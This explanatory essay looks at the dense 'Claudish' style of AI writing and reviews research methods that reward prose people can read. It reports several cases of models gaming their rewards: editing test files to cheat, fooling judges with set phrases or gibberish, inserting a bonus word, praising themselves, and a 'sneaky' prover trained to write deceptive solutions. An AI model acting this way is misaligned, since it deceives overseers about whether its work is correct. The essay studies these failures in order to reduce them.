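The OpenAI employee known as roon blames the irritation on constant exposure. Someone who reads a model's prose for eight hours a day will get sick of its habits, and might get just as sick of a human colleague's. The writer who fell out of love with Claude also wonders whether the problem is "an allergy to AI-speak".

Exposure to Claudish also makes it easier to understand. Deng says people who get used to it can follow an agent's compressed output immediately, without asking for a simpler version. He has caught himself saying "byte-identical" and calling things "gated". Xataka mentions a startup founder who is thinking of asking job applicants to translate a paragraph of Claudish, on the theory that anyone who can't hasn't spent enough time coding with agents.

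So exposure could explain heavy users' annoyance but not newcomers' confusion. It also can't explain Clark and colleagues' measurements, because they come from a program that counts word pairs, and exposure doesn't affect its counts.

### Comparing the explanations with the evidence

The explanations make somewhat different predictions, though all of them are loose enough to survive a good deal of contrary evidence.

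| Explanation | Between companies | Between chat and code | Between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice explaining things to models | Strongest where developers use this training | Strongest in technical explanations, unless the habit spreads | Follows the balance of rewards |
| Leakage from traces | Follows the style of each company's traces | Strongest after long reasoning | Changes when the traces change |
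| Communication between agents | Similar wherever developers train agents in similar ways | Strongest in code | Grows as agents do more of the work |
| House style or raters' taste | Can differ a lot | Similar in both | Can change suddenly |
| Constant exposure | Complaints follow how much people use each model | Most complaints where people spend the most time | Complaints can grow even if the text doesn't change |

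The excess of rare wording and inanimate subjects appeared in models from four developers, so a style unique to Anthropic can't explain it. But Clark and colleagues also found substantial differences between model families, so a shared pressure isn't the whole explanation. Imitation complicates the comparison, because a model trained on Claude's outputs can have Claude's style without having been through the training that produced it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 sounds like Claude to cmart, and the models that Desai and colleagues tested usually mistook its text for Claude's.

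The difference between chat and code is smaller than an explanation based on coding agents would suggest, because much of the dense wording also appeared in chats about everyday topics. Kernion's account and the one based on communication between agents both assume that the habit spread from technical work to ordinary conversation. That is plausible, since Clark and colleagues' small model also dropped "that" in constructions it hadn't practised. A house style would appear in both settings without having to spread from one to the other.

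The effects were smaller overall in the essays, possibly because they were a different genre and didn't follow a long exchange. Another possible reason is that at least one assignment named a human reader, a principal who was reconsidering the school's phone policy. One model began its essay "Dear Principal Martinez". If naming a reader makes the prose plainer, adding one to the chat and coding prompts should reduce the difficult features there too.

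According to Xataka, users can get Claude Code to explain itself in plainer language. If so, its dense explanations can't be due to a simple lack of ability. It also reports that many programmers find it easier to learn the dense style, because asking for plainer language every time uses up tokens. Standing instructions seem to work less well. Jadhav describes users filling their settings files with rules against particular phrases, which the model then breaks, and the writer who missed Opus 4.5 found that style guides made Opus 4.7 worse. These reports come from frustrated people, who have more reason to write about a rule that failed than one that worked.

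Changes between releases are the best evidence that training matters. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on nearly all of Clark and colleagues' measures. In September, before they published, Kernion said that Anthropic had struck a better balance with Opus 5.5 and that he hadn't been so satisfied with a model's writing since Opus 4.6. The measurements support his view that the writing improved, but they don't show that a change in the intended reader caused the improvement.

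Users' impressions of releases are much less reliable. Xataka says that Claudish surged with Fable 5, while cmart suggests that Fable may sound slightly less like Claude than earlier models. They may be noticing different habits, one the dense coding summaries and the other the punchy phrases in articles. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic has released a newer model, Fable 5.2, which Clark and colleagues' measurements don't cover.

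## Ways to reward prose that people can read

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can train a model to write more clearly, and researchers have published several methods that aim to do this. A model produces far more text during training than people could read, so each method needs a substitute for human readers. Researchers have used a weaker model that checks the work, examples of human writing, a reference answer, and a model of people's preferences. Developers and users can also tell the model how to write. Keeping easy problems in training or penalizing length can shorten outputs, but neither method tests whether people can follow the result.

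### A weaker model as the checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems without rewarding readability. A program checked only the final answer. The solutions got longer as the model started to solve each problem in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

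The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors judged solutions from before training reliably, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a reader most needs to spot a mistake. This is unusually direct evidence about RLVR, because people read the solutions and the reward was only for correctness, with a small KL penalty. The model's working and explanation were the same text, so the result doesn't show that a separate final answer would also become harder to check.

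To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In one set-up, the verifier used a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against it in one of two roles, assigned by the prompt. A "helpful" prover gets a high reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover gets one for convincing it with incorrect solutions.

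The game includes a sneaky role because models can learn to fool a fixed judge, as Zhao and colleagues' model did with the phrase "Thought process:". Each new verifier trains on the tricks that fooled earlier ones.

The most effective reward starts by subtracting the average verifier score for the problem. These invented scores show what a helpful prover would receive:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward |
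|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to check | 4 | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong but convincing | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Correct but hard to check | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Any solution with a below-average score gets a reward of −1, so a correct solution that the verifier can't check earns no more than a wrong one. This strongly pushes the prover to write checkable solutions, even if its accuracy drops somewhat.

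Over several rounds, the contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, this prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as legible. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

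The size of the verifier mattered. Solutions were hard to read when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size and when it was as large as the prover. Training was also unstable with the small verifier, while accuracy was high with the large one. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures. But the result with equal sizes fits the Anthropic engineer's account of Claudish, in which models learned to explain things to readers as capable as themselves.

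Small verifiers were also easier to fool. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round. No attack on verifiers ten times that size succeeded within 8,000 training steps, from the first round onward.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with training for legibility by reasoning in one text and justifying its answer in another. Reasoning models have since adopted this division, but rewarding only correct answers doesn't train them to make the justification checkable. More recently, Yu and colleagues rewarded sufficiency in reasoning traces with little effect on accuracy, so the loss may depend on the task and on how strict the checker is.

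### Human writing as the standard

Damani and colleagues call the method behind their human-sized bug fixes VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The model that tells human outputs from machine ones, the discriminator, keeps learning throughout. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A checker marks each answer 1 or 0.
3. The discriminator estimates the probability that a human wrote each correct answer.
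4. The reward is the mark multiplied by that probability.
5. GRPO updates the model, and the discriminator trains on the new answers.

In symbols, the reward is

$$R = c \cdot D(\phi(y))$$

where $c$ is the mark, $D$ is the discriminator's probability and $\phi(y)$ is the part or description of the answer that the discriminator sees. Suppose the model writes four bug fixes:

| Fix | Passes tests | Probability of being human | Advantage with tests alone | VARL reward | VARL advantage |
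|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Yes | 0.6 | +1 | 0.6 | +1.71 |
| Complete rewrite | Yes | 0.1 | +1 | 0.1 | −0.30 |
| Small edit | No | 0.9 | −1 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Complete rewrite | No | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.70 |

When the reward comes only from tests, training reinforces the working small edit and the working rewrite equally. VARL reinforces the working small edit and discourages the working rewrite. The broken small edit gets no reward, even if it looks like a human wrote it.

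VARL also discourages a model from overusing a style that people use occasionally. If a feature $z$ has frequency $\rho(z)$ in human text and $\pi(z)$ in the model's text, the best possible discriminator gives

$$D(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone, compared with 50% of the model's. If the discriminator judges stories only by tone, an ominous story scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. A tone found in 20% of human stories and 5% of the model's scores 0.8. Once the frequencies match, every tone scores 0.5, so the score no longer favors one tone over another. A fixed list of banned phrases doesn't adjust in this way, since it penalizes a phrase even when the model uses it as often as people do.

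The story experiment, which used prompts and human stories from Reddit, had a result similar to the tone example. A program can't mark a story as correct, so Damani and colleagues used a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to decide whether each story beat the human one. A different judge, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training against the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of its stories were ominous and 30% were overwritten, while almost none of the other methods' stories were overwritten. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to human ones in features such as genre, pacing and tone.

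Models judged both the quality and the style, so the 22% doesn't show what human readers would prefer. The discriminator was given only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and story length swung widely during training. The summaries made training more stable, but they probably left out small habits such as dropping "that", so the discriminator couldn't correct them. A summary that included sentence structure might work better for readability.

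On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. In a third task, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return its solution with an unchanged test file. The reward was based on the test file it returned, so the model could cheat by editing the tests. Training with VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Versions trained with RLVR alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. The examples for this task came from o4-mini rather than people, and a tenth of them contained cheating. So the method doesn't need perfect examples, but it can only teach habits that most of its examples share.

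In the story experiment, a stronger KL penalty kept the output somewhat closer to human writing, though never as close as VARL did, and limited the gain in win rate. Damani and colleagues say this is because a KL penalty compares token probabilities, while the discriminator evaluates the whole output. A cheating solution can reuse so many ordinary tokens that it barely raises the penalty.

### A reference answer as a checklist

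Some everyday questions have a good sample answer but no single correct one. For these, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the sample answer into checks that a program can run. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR).

GPT-4o-mini first lists the key points of the reference answer and picks out keywords for each. It also writes short programs that check features of the reference's style, such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score. For each key point, the content score is

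$$\frac{\text{length of the longest shared keyword sequence}}{\text{length of the longer keyword list}}$$

The shared keywords must be in the same order, though other words may come between them. Suppose the keywords for the yellowing basil are "overwatering", "soil" and "drainage". An answer that uses each once in that order scores 3/3. An answer with the keywords "soil, drainage, overwatering, soil, drainage, soil" contains the right sequence but has six keywords in all, so it scores 3/6.

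Jiang and colleagues also tried simply counting how many of the keywords appeared. The model learned to raise this count by writing extremely wordy answers. It averaged 17.8 on five open-ended tests, compared with 31.1 for the full method. The ordered version still ignores words outside the keyword list, so the basil answer could add aphids, mildew and cold draughts without losing any content points. Only the style checks, especially the one for length, would discourage this. Without the style score, the average fell to 28.3.

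They also mixed this training with ordinary RLVR on mathematics. Each version of Qwen2.5-3B in the table trained on 10,000 examples:

| Training | Mathematics average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics with RLVR | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended questions with RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Half of each, with a reward model for the open-ended half | 50.4 | 28.2 |

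In this experiment, the even mixture matched pure mathematics training on mathematics and nearly matched pure RLVRR on the open-ended tests. But the open-ended scores come from model judges and instruction-following tests, so they don't measure how easily people can read the answers. The references came from GPT-4o-mini, so the model was learning another model's style. Human-written references would fix that but cost much more.

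### Judges trained on preferences

A reward model needs no reference answer, but the model being trained can learn to exploit it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Writing-Zero*, where they trained a Qwen3 base model to write, mostly in Chinese, against an ordinary reward model that gave each answer a single score. Early in training, some answers turned into gibberish. The trained model still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, a public test, compared with 8.55 for DeepSeek R1.

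As an alternative, they built a judge that compares two answers. It writes criteria for the task and a critique, then scores each answer from 0 to 10. During training, the system picks one answer at random from each group, and the judge compares the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats the chosen one and −1 otherwise. As the model improves, the chosen answers improve too.

| Training of the Qwen3 base model | Score on the company's own writing test | Average length | Average length of self-justification |
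|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The self-justification is text explaining how well the answer meets the request, which doesn't help the reader. Training with the pairwise judge removed most of it, even though that judge predicted people's preferences less accurately than the single-score model. On 1,036 pairs of creative texts, the pairwise judge picked the preferred one 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the single-score model. So accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training. But Jia and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the judge.

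People evaluated a related model, Writing-R1, which was given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. On 166 prompts, they preferred it to the fine-tuned model 47 times, preferred the fine-tuned model 13 times, and had no preference on the rest. They preferred Writing-R1 to a version trained with the single-score reward model 28 times and preferred that version 18 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. These results are fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning helped, but only weak evidence that this particular judge works better than the single-score reward model.

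In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained language models to write a reasoning trace before answering, using an ordinary reward model that scored only the answer. They call this method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. On WildBench, a test of everyday requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.4 after this training and 42.0 after the same training without a trace.

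In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts, people preferred answers from another Llama model with a trace on 31 prompts (62%) and answers from its counterpart without one on 19. This result is encouraging, but 50 prompts are too few to settle the matter.

Two other tests show drawbacks that WildBench does not detect. MATH-500 measures mathematics, and IFEval measures whether a model follows simple instructions such as leaving out commas.

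| Model and test | At the start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, WildBench | −7.0 | 14.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 45.2% | 40.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 75.6 | 72.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen 7B, WildBench | 22.2 | 18.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 71.5 | 66.4 | 60.1 |

The Qwen model lost about ten points in mathematics from imitating another model's answers, and reinforcement learning recovered a little of that loss. By contrast, most of the fall on IFEval happened during reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether an answer followed IFEval's instructions. A program can check this easily, so it makes sense to use both kinds of reward.

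They also tested directly how easily the models would game a reward, by adding a bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, 96% of responses from the model with a trace contained it, compared with 19% from the model without one. By step 100, both had reached about 95%. The ordinary reward also encouraged some annoying habits:

| Average change during reinforcement learning | Without a trace | With a trace |
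|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Answers ending with bait for another message | +18 points | +23 points |
| Answers praising themselves | +11 points | +22 points |

So a learned judge can make a model more helpful overall while teaching it phrases that readers get tired of.

### Preferring evenly spread information

Preference training can also target information density directly. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu start with pairs of responses in which a reward model has already chosen the better one. Training then raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, where the score is

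$$r = \beta\left[\alpha\,U_{\text{global}} - (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{local}}\right]$$

Here $U_{\text{global}}$ is the standard deviation of the information per token over the whole response. $U_{\text{local}}$ measures sudden peaks and dips, and is the average over the response of $|a + c - 2b|$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the bits carried by three tokens in a row. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

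In "confirmed we can", suppose the words carry 3, 7 and 2 bits. The unevenness at "we" is |3 + 2 − 2 × 7| = 9. In "confirmed that we can", suppose the words carry 3, 3, 4 and 2 bits. The unevenness is then 1 at "that" and 3 at "we", for an average of 2. Including the optional "that" spreads the information much more evenly.

The score rewards variation across the whole response because good writing often moves between easy and dense passages, such as a greeting followed by technical detail. Li and Xu first tried to make information even throughout, as the original theory suggests, but long nonsense can also be very even. In one test that used only the global part of the score, a Mistral model's responses grew from 1,500 to 7,221 tokens on average, and its length-adjusted win rate fell from 19% to 5%.

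The final version performed about as well as SimPO, an existing method of preference training. It did better in some comparisons and worse in others, and all the judges were models. The score is also a flawed substitute for a reader because it relies on the trained model's own probabilities. The model can raise the score by changing how predictable it finds the words, without making the text easier for people to predict. Measuring the information with a separate, smaller model might help, since larger models often predict human reading times less accurately.

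### What instructions change and what training changes

An instruction such as "explain this to someone who wasn't in the session" changes the model's input but not its parameters. It is quick to try and can include details that general training can't provide, such as that the reader has just returned from two weeks' leave. But it works only while it is in the context, and only if the model can already write that way and follows the instruction reliably.

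Training changes the model's parameters, so its effects last after the instruction is removed. It can also override an instruction, as when Damani and colleagues' model learned to rewrite buggy programs despite the prompt. RLVR will probably override an instruction to "write plainly" in the same way if plain answers get no more reward than dense ones.

Training can also give an instruction an effect it didn't have before. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, asking a Llama base model to think first hardly changed its WildBench score, which was −87.6 without the request and −88.2 with it. After reinforcement learning, the version that thought first scored 7.2, and the version that answered directly scored −4.8. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the same prover network wrote honest or deceptive solutions depending on the role in its prompt, because training had rewarded the two roles differently.

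The effect of a developer's writing guidance therefore depends on where the developer puts it. In a system prompt, it changes only the replies written under that prompt. If a judge uses it as a rubric during training, the guidance and any loopholes the judge leaves open can change how the model writes by default. The Anthropic engineer describes a better balance of rewards in Opus 5.5's training, while users who ask Claude Code for plainer explanations change only the prompt.

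### Comparing the methods

| Method | Test of the prose | Effect on mathematics or code | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Timed checks by people | Less accurate than training for correctness alone | School mathematics |
| VARL | Edit size, model judges | Bug fixing about as accurate as with RLVR | Bug fixes, stories, arithmetic puzzles |
| RLVRR | Model judges, instruction tests | No loss of mathematics accuracy in the even mixture | General requests, mathematics, code |
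| Pairwise writing judge | People's preferences on 166 prompts, model judges | – | Writing, mainly Chinese |
| Model-rewarded thinking | People's rankings on 50 prompts, model judges | Unchanged for Llama, lower for Qwen after imitation | Chat, writing, knowledge, mathematics |
| Even information density | Model judges, use of "that" | – | General requests |

The prover-verifier game has the best evidence from human readers, because the contractors had to use the text to judge whether a solution was right. A reader can prefer one answer to another without fully understanding either. But the game covers the fewest kinds of writing, and it needs problems with known answers to train the verifier. VARL and RLVRR cover more kinds and lose little or no accuracy in these tests, but the evidence about their prose comes from programs and models.

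These methods could be combined. For a coding agent's summary, the reward could be the unit-test result multiplied by the share of questions about the change that a small model answers correctly from the summary alone. Without access to the session, the small model would have as little context for labels like "option 2" and "the 41" as a colleague back from leave. Researchers would still need to time people reading the summaries and ask them the same questions, because a model can also learn to write in ways that suit the small model but not people.
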